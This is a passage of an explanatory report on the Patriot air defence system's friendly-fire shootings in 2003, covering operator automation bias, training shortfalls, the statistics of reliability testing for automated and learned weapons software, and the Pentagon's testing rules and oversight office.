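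A system with high average accuracy can still fall below that threshold in some conditions. Suppose a system classifies 1,000 tracks and gets 99 per cent of the 900 ordinary ones right but only 60 per cent of the 100 ambiguous ones. Its overall accuracy is 95 per cent. A crew who knew only that figure would trust the system far too much on the ambiguous tracks, where they might do better without it.

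Hawley and colleagues wanted training to cover a system's expected reliability, the causes of its errors, and the situations in which those causes arise. Developers would have to push the system to its limits in tests and be "brutally honest" with crews about the results. Even then, Hawley and colleagues were unsure whether well-prepared operators could adjust their trust from one situation to the next, and they called for much more research.

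### From a survey to a control station

The cadet study covered only part of what an air defence crew does. Participants could show automation bias only by switching to a wrong answer. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system gives no alert. Yet the main danger for a Patriot crew in automatic mode is failing to stop a mistaken launch.

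The advice in the experiment was wrong far more often than anyone would accept from a weapon in service, which probably made participants look more careful than an experienced crew would be. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies in which people showed more automation bias when an aid was always highly accurate than when its accuracy varied.

Horowitz and Kahn had argued that members of the public could stand in for military personnel, because identifying aircraft is a fairly low-level task and there was no reason to expect the two groups to do it differently. However, the cadets later performed the task differently from the public. Soldiers at a Patriot console could differ from both groups, since many are enlisted and have different training and experience. Kahn and colleagues recommend repeating the experiment with sergeants and with officers later in their careers.

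Participants also worked alone and without orders. An army's procedures can require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy warrants, as the US Army's did with Patriot before 2003. The error then begins with the organisation, and an officer whose own trust is well calibrated might still have to follow the procedures. Kahn and colleagues suggest studying this in laboratory experiments with teams.

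### Long watches and fading skills

The cadets took a median of 12 minutes to complete the survey, while a Patriot crew may watch a quiet screen for hours. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) is the published version of the paper in which Hawley warned about Patriot in 1992. It cites research showing that even highly motivated people find it difficult to watch a source of information for more than about half an hour when little happens on it. Designers often respond by making operators keep a log, but operators can write entries without thinking about what they mean.

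Operators who mostly watch also get out of practice. Cobb, Brent and colleagues (2014), in *An Alternative Front End Analysis Strategy for Complex Systems*, a report from the Army's behavioural research institute, cite defence analysts who predicted that Patriot operators' performance would fall quickly after a period without use. The analysts based this prediction on a model that forecasts forgetting from a task's description, not on measurements of real crews. They also thought further practice might not improve the remaining skills unless it included new and harder situations.

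Automation can prevent people from becoming skilled in the first place. Hawley and colleagues draw on the psychologist Gary Klein, who argues that software that filters information can hide the cues experts use, so beginners never learn to connect those cues with what is happening outside. Beginners may also become passive and wait for the machine to identify what matters.

Trainees on a manual system can start with simple situations and move on to complex ones, but an automated system often doesn't allow this progression because it either runs the process or leaves it to the operator. Hawley and colleagues leave open whether Patriot crews should first learn to fight an air battle with less automation.

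### Rote drills and short courses

The Army's board of inquiry into the 2003 shootings criticised Patriot training for emphasising "rote drills" over high-level judgement. The 2005 report by Hawley and colleagues divides human tasks into three types, which helps to explain why this mattered. Skill-based behaviour, such as entering a command, needs almost no conscious thought. Rule-based behaviour follows a known rule for a recognised situation. In knowledge-based behaviour, no rule fits and the person has to work out what is going on and what to do.

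An automated system takes over much of the skill-based and rule-based work and leaves people with the knowledge-based work, but drills mostly train people in the first two kinds. A drill suits a job like setting up a battery, which follows a fixed sequence, but in an air battle the right next step depends on what the crew have just seen. The 2006 report warns that a trainee could pass every individual task and still be "clueless" about fighting the air battle as a whole.

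Judgement takes much longer to learn. Hawley and colleagues cite estimates that people need at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become entry-level experts in a complex activity. Other researchers put the figure at 10,000 hours. The 2006 report compares this with the training times of Patriot crews and of two similar groups:

| Job | Time to qualify | How trainees spend it |
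|---|---|---|
| US Patriot officer | About 8 months | A four-month course, then as little as four months in a unit |
| US Patriot enlisted operator | About 9 months | A 19-week course, more than half of it on maintenance, then as little as four months in a unit |
| Israeli Patriot officer | At least 31 months | Several courses, with long periods of supervised or junior duty between them |
| US air traffic controller for flights between airports | 28 to 40 months | Four months at an academy, then a two- to three-year apprenticeship |

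Israeli operators also take regular practical exams after they qualify, and anyone who fails comes off alert duty automatically. Hands-on training at the American air traffic academy has either roughly one instructor for every two students or two instructors for each student; the report's description is unclear.

The comparison shows that other organisations consider such jobs much harder to learn than the US Army did. It does not show that longer training prevents mistaken shootings, because Hawley and colleagues did not compare the error rates of crews with different amounts of training. They say that neither the Israelis nor the air traffic authority necessarily has the right answer. The Israeli total also includes general officer training that has little to do with Patriot.

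Short training courses do more harm when soldiers rotate quickly, because soldiers leave before they can make up for the short course by learning on the job. Hawley described Patriot units in Armed Forces Journal as very turbulent places. Two wars caused some of the turnover, but much of it came from the Army's normal personnel system. American air traffic controllers also move, but those who transfer to another centre must start on-the-job training again before working there alone.

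### What a simulator without false tracks teaches

If a trainee practises on simulated attacks in which every missile on the screen is real, firing is always correct. Checking an object's speed or asking another unit about it takes time and never reveals a mistake. The trainee therefore learns to fire quickly and skip the checks, and the instructor's feedback reinforces this. Even if the simulator reproduces the console perfectly, the trainee may learn that the software has no limits.

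Leaving out friendly aircraft has a similar effect. Suppose, for illustration, that the software recognises every real missile and mistakes one friendly aircraft in 1,000 for a missile, an invented error rate. In a simulation without friendly aircraft, every missile warning is true. The Defense Science Board reported that there were about 4,000 friendly objects for every enemy one in the 2003 war. At that ratio, the same software would produce four false warnings for every true one. A crew cannot learn how much to trust the warnings by training in a simulator with the wrong mix of traffic.

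Adding the missing faults to the simulator is hard. Hawley and colleagues point out that nobody can simulate an undiscovered fault. Even when engineers expect a fault, they may not know how the system will behave when it occurs. In Kuwait, Raytheon's trainer knew about the false missile tracks but could not reproduce them for practice.

Trainees also learn less from faults they see too often. After a group has used a scenario about three times, trainees recognise it and begin to play it like a game. The Defense Science Board recommended scenarios that were confusing and included "unbriefed surprises", but Hawley and colleagues warned against simply copying the events of 2003, because crews would learn to spot those particular faults and the next war would bring different ones. They thought instructors should present each fault as one example of a wider class, and explain why a decision was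 good or bad as well as whether it was correct.

Later experience fits this warning. According to Hawley, Patriot training now includes incidents like those of 2003, and trainees learn how to query the system about a doubtful track. Yet similar incidents still occurred in operational tests of new Patriot software, particularly when events went off script and operators faced something they had not trained for. Hawley does not say how many there were, so it is unclear whether the new training made them rarer.

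### What the Army tried and what it kept

The Army Research Laboratory's first assessment of the shootings, in 2004, led to a five-year project with the Army's air defence community. Part of the work concerned the system itself, including the Weapon Safe setting. Hawley's team was mildly surprised to find that design changes kept creating a need for more training, because they changed how crews were supposed to use the system.

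The rest of the work concerned training. A training facility let Patriot crews practise with the other units involved in an engagement, but its staff often had to give the crews remedial lessons first. Hawley's team and the air defence school therefore developed a trial course to fill the gap between basic lessons and this advanced practice. They used separate training equipment instead of relying on Patriot's built-in practice software, and recruited expert soldiers as instructors.

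The course relied on deliberate practice, in which trainees work on specific skills while an expert watches closely and corrects them. Hawley's team had found that much of the training in Patriot units was closer to free play. Soldiers ran through a scenario with little supervision or feedback, so they could repeat a mistake many times without anyone pointing it out.

The team tried the course on soldiers from an operational Patriot unit. Armed Forces Journal reports positive results for both the training's effectiveness and the soldiers' response to it. The article gives no scores and mentions no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how much deliberate practice improves a crew's judgement.

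Afterwards the Army let units acquire the separate training equipment, but it did little to adopt deliberate practice, which the team considered the most important part. Buying equipment was easier than finding expert instructors and keeping crews together long enough to learn from them. Hawley's article cites more than 50 years of military research in which teaching design often mattered more than equipment or simulator realism.

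In 2014 the Army had not yet settled on a way to identify what Patriot crews needed to learn. Cobb and colleagues proposed adding studies of teamwork and expertise to the usual lists of individual tasks, and the air defence school agreed to try this on Patriot's air battle training. Meanwhile, pressure was growing across the military to shorten initial courses and send soldiers to their units sooner.

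Three years later, Hawley listed several improvements. The Army had accepted that Patriot is not always right, and it had added more oversight of decisions to fire. But training was not much longer, and most of the new material added to or changed old courses.

Nearly all this evidence comes from people who wanted the reforms. Hawley helped design the trial course and then reported on its results and what became of it. Cobb and colleagues worked for a different Army institute but relied heavily on Hawley's reports. An independent test could have compared crews from the old and new courses on the same unfamiliar scenarios, counting both the friendly aircraft they shot at and the missiles they let through.

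### Too much trust and too little

Such a test would need to count both kinds of error, because a crew can easily reduce one by making more of the other. A crew that never fires, for example, will never hit a friendly aircraft but will not stop any real missiles either. Hawley and his co-authors wanted operators to avoid both "blind faith and wholesale mistrust". The battery that shot down a US Navy jet in 2003 went from the first to the second within a day. Its officers did not respond to the 15 false missiles that later appeared on its screen, and they would not have responded if one had been real.

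Distrust is most dangerous in a mass missile attack. Hawley criticizes Patriot's automatic mode but still considers a high level of automation clearly necessary in such an attack. A crew with one minute to check 12 missiles arriving together would have five seconds for each, less time than the cadets had to look at a single picture.

People can also make a reliable system worse by interfering. Lauren Kahn, one of the researchers behind the cadet study, gives an example in a piece published by Perry World House. The Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from an aircraft carrier, because the computer sets the correct climb angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilots still monitor the launch.

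The catapult is a strong argument against requiring human control everywhere, but a weaker one for automatic fire. Engineers know the conditions of a launch well and can test them repeatedly, and the flight computer does not have to identify the aircraft it is flying. A Patriot battery has to identify objects it has not encountered before, possibly with faulty equipment or missing signals. Its software can calculate an interception faster than any person, but that speed does not protect anyone if the software has misidentified the target.

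Too much trust in a system may attract more attention than too little. Kahn and colleagues cite psychological research in which people judged harmful inaction less harshly than harmful action, even when the outcome was the same. A crew that shoots down a friendly aircraft can expect an investigation, but if a crew hesitates and lets a missile through, others may conclude that the enemy's attack succeeded. The accident record could therefore make distrust look safer than it is.

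Hawley thinks crews can learn calibrated trust only gradually, through experience of when the system works and when it needs checking. But a mass attack leaves too little time to decide how far to trust the software, so commanders have to decide beforehand, when they choose the firing mode and plan the routes of friendly aircraft. Unless their crews have already fought off such an attack, commanders have to rely largely on test results.

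## Why more complex systems need more testing: the statistics

If testers fly friendly aircraft past an air defence battery 100 times, a battery that wrongly engages one friendly aircraft in 50 still has about a 13 per cent chance of making no errors. Commanders need error rates far lower than one in 50, and testers need many more trials to demonstrate such rates.

### The rule of three

If a system completes n independent trials without a failure, statisticians can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate is at most about 3/n. After 100 trials without a failure, that limit is about 3 per cent.

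To derive the rule, call the chance of failure in one trial p. The chance of success is then 1 − p, and the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The limit is the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so np ≈ 3 and p ≈ 3/n.

The rule is best known in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injured blood vessel. The true risk could still have been as high as 4 in 1,000 or 12 in 100, depending on the size of the series.

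Coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in the 2003 Iraq war. An air defence weapon that wrongly engaged one friendly aircraft in every 10,000 sorties would be expected to make about four such errors in a war of that size.

| Error rate per friendly sortie | Expected false engagements in 41,000 sorties | Failure-free trials needed to show a rate this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 3,000 |
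| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.41 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 410,000 | 0.1 | 1.23 million |

At 100 passes a day, 30,000 trials would take 300 days, and 1.23 million would take almost 34 years. These figures also apply only if the weapon makes no errors during the test. After a single error, testers would need about 47,000 trials instead of 30,000 to show an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

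A weapon with Patriot's 2003 error rate, about one friendly aircraft shot down for every 20,000 sorties, would have about a 98 per cent chance of passing a test of 500 flights without a mistake. Even in a test of 30,000 flights, its chance would be about 23 per cent.

### A limit is not an estimate

The rule gives the highest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a test with no failures. The true rate may be much lower, and treating the limit as the best estimate can lead to bad decisions. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, describe the case of Smith's newborn daughter, who tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. Under the rule of three, the test's false alarm rate could be as high as 3 in 13,000. With that figure, the estimated chance that the baby had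 the disorder was 1.8 per cent. When they also took account of what experts knew about the test, the estimate rose to 5.3 per cent.

A missile warning poses the same problem. Suppose a system recognises every real missile and has passed 30,000 friendly aircraft without a false alarm, so its false alarm rate is at most about 1 in 10,000. At the 2003 ratio of about 4,000 friendly aircraft to each missile, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would produce 0.4 false warnings for every true one, so about 71 per cent of warnings would be true. If the real rate were 1 in 100,000, about 96 per cent would be true. A planner who taught crews the 71 per cent figure to protect friendly aircraft could make them hesitate over real missiles.

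### What the calculation assumes

The rule of three requires independent trials. If testers fly the same two aircraft along the same route all afternoon, the later flights add little new information. Counting each flight as a separate trial therefore makes the weapon look safer than the evidence warrants.

Errors in war may also come in clusters, for instance while two radars interfere with each other. Clustering leaves the expected number of false engagements at 4.1 but widens the range of likely outcomes. If errors were independent, a war of 41,000 sorties would have less than a 2 per cent chance of passing without a false engagement. With clustering, many wars might pass without any, and an unlucky one might have a dozen.

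The calculation also treats each sortie as one opportunity for error. This overstates the danger for aircraft that never came near a Patriot battery and understates it for those that passed several on the way out and again on the way back. The Defense Science Board thought that, with about 60 batteries in place, the possible observations of friendly aircraft ran into the millions. If each of one million observations carried a separate 1 in 10,000 risk, the expected number of false engagements would be 100. Reducing that to 0.1 would require an error rate of 1 in 10 million, and showing that rate would take 30 million trials without an error. The number of trials needed probably lies between the per-sortie and per-observation figures, because successive observations of one aircraft are far from independent.

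Finally, test conditions have to resemble those in war. Tests usually make a system look better than it really is, because the transponders work, the flight routes are known and the crews are rested. Schraagen, in *Bounded Autonomy*, quotes a warning that engineers can demonstrate almost anything if they make the conditions ideal enough. Tests can also make a system look worse than it is, if testers choose difficult cases that are rare in service.

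A failure that occurs once in a million ordinary flights may seem negligible, but an enemy who discovers its cause can trigger it every time. Randomly chosen trials can't measure that risk, however many are run, so testers have to look for weaknesses as an enemy would.

### How conditions multiply

Testers could try to cover every combination of conditions that might matter. For a Patriot-like system, they might list the type of object, its speed, height and direction, the state of its transponder, the number of other aircraft nearby, the distance to the next radar, the amount of jamming, the state of the data link, and the battery's mode settings. With four possible values for each of these ten factors, there are 4^10, or 1,048,576, combinations. An eleventh would raise the total to more than four million.

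Testers who ran each combination once would still learn little about failure rates. After one success, the upper 95 per cent confidence limit on the failure rate for that combination is 95 per cent. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 per cent in every combination would take about 300 runs of each without a failure, or some 315 million runs in all.

Software testers have a much cheaper way to search for faults. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency, explain how to cover every pair of settings without running every full combination. Ten factors form 45 pairs, and each pair has 16 possible settings, such as a silent transponder with heavy jamming. That makes 720 pairs of settings to try. Each run fixes all ten factors and so tries 45 of them at once. A program can arrange the runs so that they overlap very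 little:

| What the tests cover | Settings to cover | Runs needed |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair of factors | 720 | 30 |
| Every group of three | 7,680 | 151 |
| Every group of four | 53,760 | 657 |
| All ten together | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |

This works because most software failures depend on only a few factors. In one NASA database system, 67 per cent of failures depended on a single factor and another 26 per cent on a pair. No failure in any of the systems that Kuhn and colleagues examined, including medical devices and a web browser, needed more than six factors. They still warn that testing only pairs may miss 10 to 40 per cent of faults, or more.

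Testing every pair of settings can miss failures like the loss of the British Tornado in 2003, which combined a missile-like flight path, a transponder that probably failed, missing IFF codes and no data link. Four factors with four settings each can combine in 256 ways, and 30 runs can include at most 30 of them. A 30-run test of every pair would probably have missed that exact combination, though it might have found a simpler version of the problem.

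The method also depends on choosing the right settings. Testers have to reduce a continuous quantity, such as running time, to a few values, usually taken from the specification. For Patriot before 1991, they might have chosen one, two, four and eight hours. The system would probably have passed at all four, and the tests would not have revealed the clock error behind the Dhahran failure.

A weapon's sensors also add randomness that ordinary software testers seldom face. A coding fault usually appears whenever certain settings occur together, so one run with those settings can expose it. But a radar may classify the same kind of aircraft correctly nine times and wrongly the tenth. Thirty well-chosen runs can find faults that thousands of similar flights would miss, but they are too few to show that an error rate is low.

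Larger programs also contain more mistakes. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, which rigorous testing can reduce to between 0.1 and 0.5. Even at 0.1 errors per 1,000 lines, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines of code would contain about 2,000 errors. Many would never cause a failure, but testers cannot know in advance which ones will.

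Some automation is simple enough to test thoroughly. In *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems*, Sparrow, Tate and colleagues (2018) give the example of anti-lock brakes, which react when a single, easily understood measurement crosses a threshold. They expect testing to become harder as designers add sensors and let the software control more actions.

### Components that learn from data

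Testers of ordinary software can look up the right output in a specification. Developers make a learned component by giving it many labelled examples, such as pictures marked "tank" or "no tank", and adjusting it until its answers match the labels. Testers can check it against more labelled pictures, but they have no specification that covers every picture it might receive.

Testers also cannot reduce an image to ten factors with four settings each. Even a small picture of 100 by 100 pixels has 10,000 inputs, and people may not recognise the combinations that matter. Scharre describes experiments from the mid-2010s in which image classifiers identified patterns resembling television static as animals or objects, with more than 99.6 per cent confidence. A tester relying on intuition would probably not have tried those images.

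Failures are especially likely outside the range of the training data. Sparrow and colleagues give the example of a system that has learned to recognise cats only from pictures of house cats and tigers. It will probably do badly with cougars, even if its code contains no mistakes. If the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, they would contain no cougars either, and the system could score very well.

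Rare targets cause a related problem. Developers may have only a handful of recordings of a particular missile and use them over and over in training. The system can then learn peculiarities of those recordings instead of the missile's general features. Testing it on some of the same recordings won't reveal this.

Sparrow and colleagues conclude that random sampling cannot solve the problem for complex autonomous systems, because nobody knows how often each situation will occur in service. They want testers to be able to follow the system's internal steps. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, the software might have misidentified the pedestrian, misjudged the pedestrian's position, predicted that the road would be clear in time, or detected the danger but left the response to the driver. The accident would look the same from outside in all four cases, but the conditions in which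 it could happen again would differ.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test & Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems* acknowledges that the methods and tools for this work are still emerging.

### Testing again after an update

Earlier trials may no longer count after an update. When engineers change one isolated part of an ordinary program, they can often show which parts the change could affect and retest only those. But retraining a learned component can change its output for any input, including those it used to handle correctly. If each version needed 30,000 trials without a failure, a developer who retrained the component every month would need 360,000 a year.

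Even conventional updates can make a system worse in some respects. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, reported that a Patriot software version tested in the early 2010s performed better than its predecessor against some threats and worse against others. An average over all threats could have hidden the decline.

The previous version's record can still reduce the number of new trials needed, if the versions are similar enough. Winkler and colleagues show how this works with a new dye for X-ray patients. The old dye caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients, and none of the first 167 patients given the new dye had one. From those 167 patients alone, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the risk at 1.8 per cent. After combining the new result with a prior judgement that the two dyes were probably similar, they put the limit at 0.11 per cent. The difference comes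 entirely from that judgement. For a weapon, testers would have to justify such a judgement with evidence about what had changed, and they would have little such evidence for a fully retrained component.

Some systems could keep learning after the military fields them, so the weapon in use would gradually become different from the one testers examined. Sparrow and colleagues suggest letting such a system learn but not act on what it learns until people have reviewed the changes.

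### The same fault in every battery

Weapons that run identical software can all fail at once. Suppose an army has 60 batteries, and a new decoy has a 10 per cent chance of fooling each one. If the batteries fail independently, the decoy will fool about six, and the chance that it fools all 60 is practically zero. If they all run the same software and receive similar data, there may be a 10 per cent chance that it fools all 60. The average number fooled is six in both cases, but an army can usually recover from losing six batteries and might not recover from losing 60.

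Sparrow and colleagues call these "coherent failures". Scharre gives an example from the first deployment of F-22 fighters to the Pacific, when eight of them suffered a total computer failure as they crossed the International Date Line. Everyone knew about the date line, but testing had not covered crossing it. Scharre therefore argues that militaries should consider the damage that all weapons of one type could do together, as well as the damage from a single weapon.

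Shared faults also make a second system less useful as a check on the first. If two independent systems each misidentify one aircraft in 100, both will misidentify the same aircraft only once in 10,000 cases. If they share the fault, their agreement adds almost no evidence that the identification is correct, as may have happened with the two Patriot batteries at Karbala.

Testers cannot solve this problem by using more copies of the weapon. If 60 identical batteries track the same flight, the result is closer to one trial of the software than to 60. But identical software has one advantage over human crews, because engineers who correct a fault in one battery can correct it in all of them.

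### Simulation and its own tests

Militaries already accept some risks that are too small to measure by trials. Sparrow and colleagues note that weapons containing explosives typically enter service after analysts put the chance of a catastrophic failure below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million. By the rule of three, showing this directly would take 3 million to 30 million failure-free trials. Analysts instead combine several kinds of evidence, including the design, component tests, and simulations.

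Simulation makes it practical to test a system in a very large number of engagements. A computer might run 1.23 million in days, and testers can focus on conditions where the software seems close to a mistake. When a simulated engagement goes wrong, they can try to reproduce the failure with real equipment. The simulation does not have to be perfect for this purpose, because a failure that occurs only in simulation just creates some extra work.

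Using a simulation to show that failures are rare is much harder. A simulator that left out the radar interference that caused Patriot's probable false tracks in 2003 could run a million engagements without producing one such track. The rule of three would then give a very low upper limit on the simulator's failure rate, but that limit would not be valid for the weapon.

Testers therefore have to compare the simulator with reality. They can record its predictions for a varied set of conditions, run those conditions live, and see whether the results match. But if 300 live trials all match, the simulator could still be wrong in up to 1 per cent of cases, which is thousands of times the error rate of 1 in 410,000 that the simulated runs were supposed to establish. Not every mismatch would hide a dangerous error, but testers also have to understand the physics and the software to be confident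 in such a low rate.

### Restricting use and monitoring the weapon

Commanders can also reduce the testing needed by restricting where and how they use the weapon. If they fix three of the ten factors, for instance by allowing automatic fire only with a working data link, no neighbouring radar and no jamming, the number of combinations falls from 1,048,576 to 16,384. Schraagen points out that operators of close-in weapons, the automatic guns that defend ships at short range, already limit the guns to targets that approach at certain speeds and angles. However, these limits apply to friendly and enemy aircraft alike, so the guns will also destroy a friendly aircraft that falls within them.

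Keeping friendly aircraft away from the batteries reduces the opportunities for error. If safe corridors meant that only one sortie in ten passed within reach of a battery, the 41,000 sorties would become 4,100 exposures. An error rate of 1 in 41,000 would then bring the expected number of false engagements down to 0.1, and testers could demonstrate that rate with about 123,000 error-free trials instead of 1.23 million. This works only if aircraft, including damaged ones and those short of fuel, can stay in the corridors.

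A third approach is run-time monitoring, in which a separate, simpler program checks the weapon while it operates. The monitor might withhold fire when a track lies outside the tested conditions or when two sensors disagree. If it stops 99 of every 100 false engagements, the main software needs an error rate of only 1 in 4,100 for the overall rate to reach 1 in 410,000. Showing that the main software meets its rate would take about 12,300 trials without an error. Testers would also have to run the monitor against about 300 false engagements, and it would have to stop every one.

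The saving disappears if the same fault causes both programs to make the same mistake. A monitor that compared a track's speed with that of a typical missile might have stopped some of Patriot's mistakes, but without an independent source of information it would have approved a false track that moved like a missile. The monitor must also allow engagements of real missiles, so testers have to count the missiles it wrongly keeps the weapon from intercepting.

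### What a test result tells an operator

A single reliability score leaves out the conditions in which it was measured. *Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* gives the example of a rifle that rarely jams in a laboratory but jams more often in a sandy desert. In the desert, a trained marine who keeps the sand out will get better results than a beginner. The article therefore treats reliability as a property of a weapon used for a particular task, in a particular place, by a particular user.

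A weapon can also behave exactly as tested and still hit the wrong target. Anti-radiation missiles generally home in on the strongest radio source in their search area and cannot tell whether that source is military or civilian. A crew that knows only that the missile nearly always hits the strongest source might fire it where that source is a civilian transmitter.

Scores for separate components can be just as misleading. CNAS (2025) warns that technical measures of an AI system or its parts may not correspond directly to operational performance. An image recogniser could score higher on a standard set of pictures without helping a crew who mostly see targets through smoke.

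A useful test result would be, for example, that a particular software version made no false engagements in 3,000 varied passes by friendly aircraft with working transponders and no other radar nearby. A commander could infer that the error rate in those conditions was probably below 1 in 1,000. If a second battery then switched on its radar a few kilometres away, the commander would have to treat the error rate as unknown until someone tested the two batteries together.

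## What test programmes have found and who was told

During a test of new Patriot software in about 2006, crews were still making the kinds of mistakes that had led to the 2003 shootings. The Army officer who represented the system's users asked how specialists had missed so much after spending more than 20 years assessing how well soldiers could work with Patriot. In response, Hawley's team reviewed the available assessments and test reports from the mid-1980s onward.

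### Twenty years of Patriot reports

After operational tests revealed the misclassified tracks, the developers looked for technical solutions, such as more artificial intelligence and ways of recognising an aircraft without relying on a reply from it. Their software upgrades did not fully solve the problem. Meanwhile, the Army assumed, according to Hawley, that operators would make up for the software's errors, but no test checked whether they could.

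Testers could have checked this by showing crews tracks that the software had misclassified and counting how many they caught before firing. Suppose the software mistakes one friendly aircraft in 100 for a missile. Crews who catch nine of every ten mistakes will fire on one friendly aircraft in 1,000, while crews who catch only one in ten will fire on nine in 1,000. A test of the software alone would give the same error rate in both cases.

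The reports were less informative about the crews. They never discussed what Hawley considers the two main causes of the crews' difficulties in 2003. The first is that operators became less able to supervise Patriot effectively as engineers automated more of it. The second is that operators needed more expertise than their training gave them.

The way the Army assessed crews helps to explain this omission. Questionnaires were a weak tool because operators who are new to a function often "don't know what they don't know", so they may be satisfied with a system they do not understand. The Army also classed soldiers' performance in tests as a support issue, not as part of the system's performance. It divided the work among specialists in separate fields, such as training and equipment design, and nobody was responsible for asking how more automation would change the training crews needed.

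Hawley's review is good evidence that testers knew about the misclassified tracks, but it does not show how serious the problem looked at the time. It gives no error rates from the old reports and does not say how many of them mentioned the problem. Hawley also read the reports knowing what had happened in 2003, although he says his team tried to avoid hindsight bias.

### A test that followed a script

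In the later test, the Army tried out its fire coordination centre. The new software, Post-Deployment Build 6, was supposed to correct many of the faults that had contributed to the 2003 shootings. The test unit trained from autumn 2005 to summer 2006. Hawley's team watched the soldiers complete the scheduled training events without reaching the required standard. During the test, the system lost and mismatched tracks and dropped network connections.

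Test planners sometimes cope with badly prepared crews by restricting or scripting events so that the crews can manage them. Hawley saw this often during the test. GAO calls the result a "hollow test", in which the organisers hold the required event but learn little about the system. In 1990 Hawley and a colleague had already reviewed a sample of operational tests and found that poorly prepared participants were one of the most common reasons why tests left their questions unanswered.

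Scripted tests can also hide the conditions in which crews fail. The errors Hawley reported from later Patriot tests occurred particularly when events went off script, so removing surprises may produce a better result from the same crew and software.

The 2006 test showed how the new software worked with soldiers the Army had trained. The Army's evaluation centre concluded that operators needed more training to use the software than the Army's training standard provided.

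Hawley's team came under "enormous pressure" to support a conditional release, which would let the Army field the software on a promise to correct the problems later. The request contained what Hawley calls the usual "all is well with the system" comments and mostly omitted the crews' difficulties, so a commander who read only the request would have learned little about the errors in the test.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

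The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, the 2023 rules on autonomy in weapons, addresses several of these failures. It requires realistic developmental and operational testing of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, however the military buys it. Testers must allow for an enemy who adapts and look for behaviour the designers did not anticipate. For a weapon that uses AI, they must also confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data.

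Engineers often change a weapon after its first operational test. The directive requires new tests to check that these changes have not weakened critical safety features. If a change creates a new operating state, the Pentagon's independent operational test office (DOT&E) can order separate tests of that state. A change in how the weapon moves between states may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

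These rules might still have missed one of the problems of 2003. Commanders put launchers in standby while batteries stayed in automatic mode, which meant that a routine order to return a launcher to ready would fire it. Engineers had not changed the system, so a rule about system changes might not have led to a new test. The directive's interface rules would have been more useful, because they call for displays that clearly indicate which actions the operator has to perform and which the system will. A Patriot screen designed this way might have warned the officer that the launcher would fire.

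The directive also requires senior commanders to use these weapons in ways consistent with their testing and their operators' training. Commanders can do this only if somebody has told them what conditions the tests covered.

The directive calls for "sufficient confidence" in a weapon but does not specify how many trials it must pass or what error rate is acceptable. It makes senior officials responsible for setting minimum standards of risk and reliability. It also says that reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level does not mean avoiding all risk by never firing, which is sensible for a weapon that has to stop missiles. But a commander cannot tell from the directive whether an approved weapon has passed 30 trials or 30,000.

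The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) sets a 90-day deadline for updating the directive and orders a review every year. In July, Tan described the update as still pending. The deadline passed in early September, and no replacement for the 2023 text appears to have become public by early December.

The same memorandum ordered officials to propose, within 120 days, standard methods for testing national security AI, and to create a curriculum on what AI systems can and cannot do. It defines robustness as the ability to keep performing in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". Testing for robustness in this sense would mean testing systems beyond their specifications, which might have exposed Patriot's clock error.

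CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the new directive should also cover software that combines sensor data, assigns targets and decides what to strike. People tend to apply the current definition to the drone or missile, although the software that directs it may make the important choices. Testers could then confirm that a drone reliably hits its assigned target but not check how often the software assigns the wrong one.

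### Ten AI projects

A GAO survey published in October 2026 suggests that practice varies among the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. GAO questioned ten officials about ten of them, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six said their teams had identified risks in using the systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's 2021 principles for responsible AI. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

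The six officials who reported risks may have been doing their jobs better than the other four, since a team that has found no risks may not have looked hard enough. Some projects were also at an early stage. It is more worrying that three officials did not know about monitoring, because monitoring is how a military would notice that field conditions no longer resemble test conditions.

The sample is too small to estimate how common these gaps are across 300 projects, and the survey did not measure how often the systems made mistakes. The office that helps teach Pentagon staff about the principles had people in only three of its ten authorised posts in February 2026.

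### Cuts to the independent test office

The military services run most of their own tests, and DOT&E provides an independent check. It sets testing policy, approves the operational test plans of major programmes and reports its findings to Congress. Directive 3000.09 also requires it to oversee test standards for autonomous weapons and set standards for the data that programmes collect after fielding.

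In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's operational testing office (DOT&E) to cut its staff to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, and to end its contractor support within seven days. He also replaced its acting director. Hegseth said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons, according to Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The Pentagon expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Elizabeth Warren said the cuts put soldiers at risk, and asked how it could be efficient to "gut the office responsible for testing our equipment".

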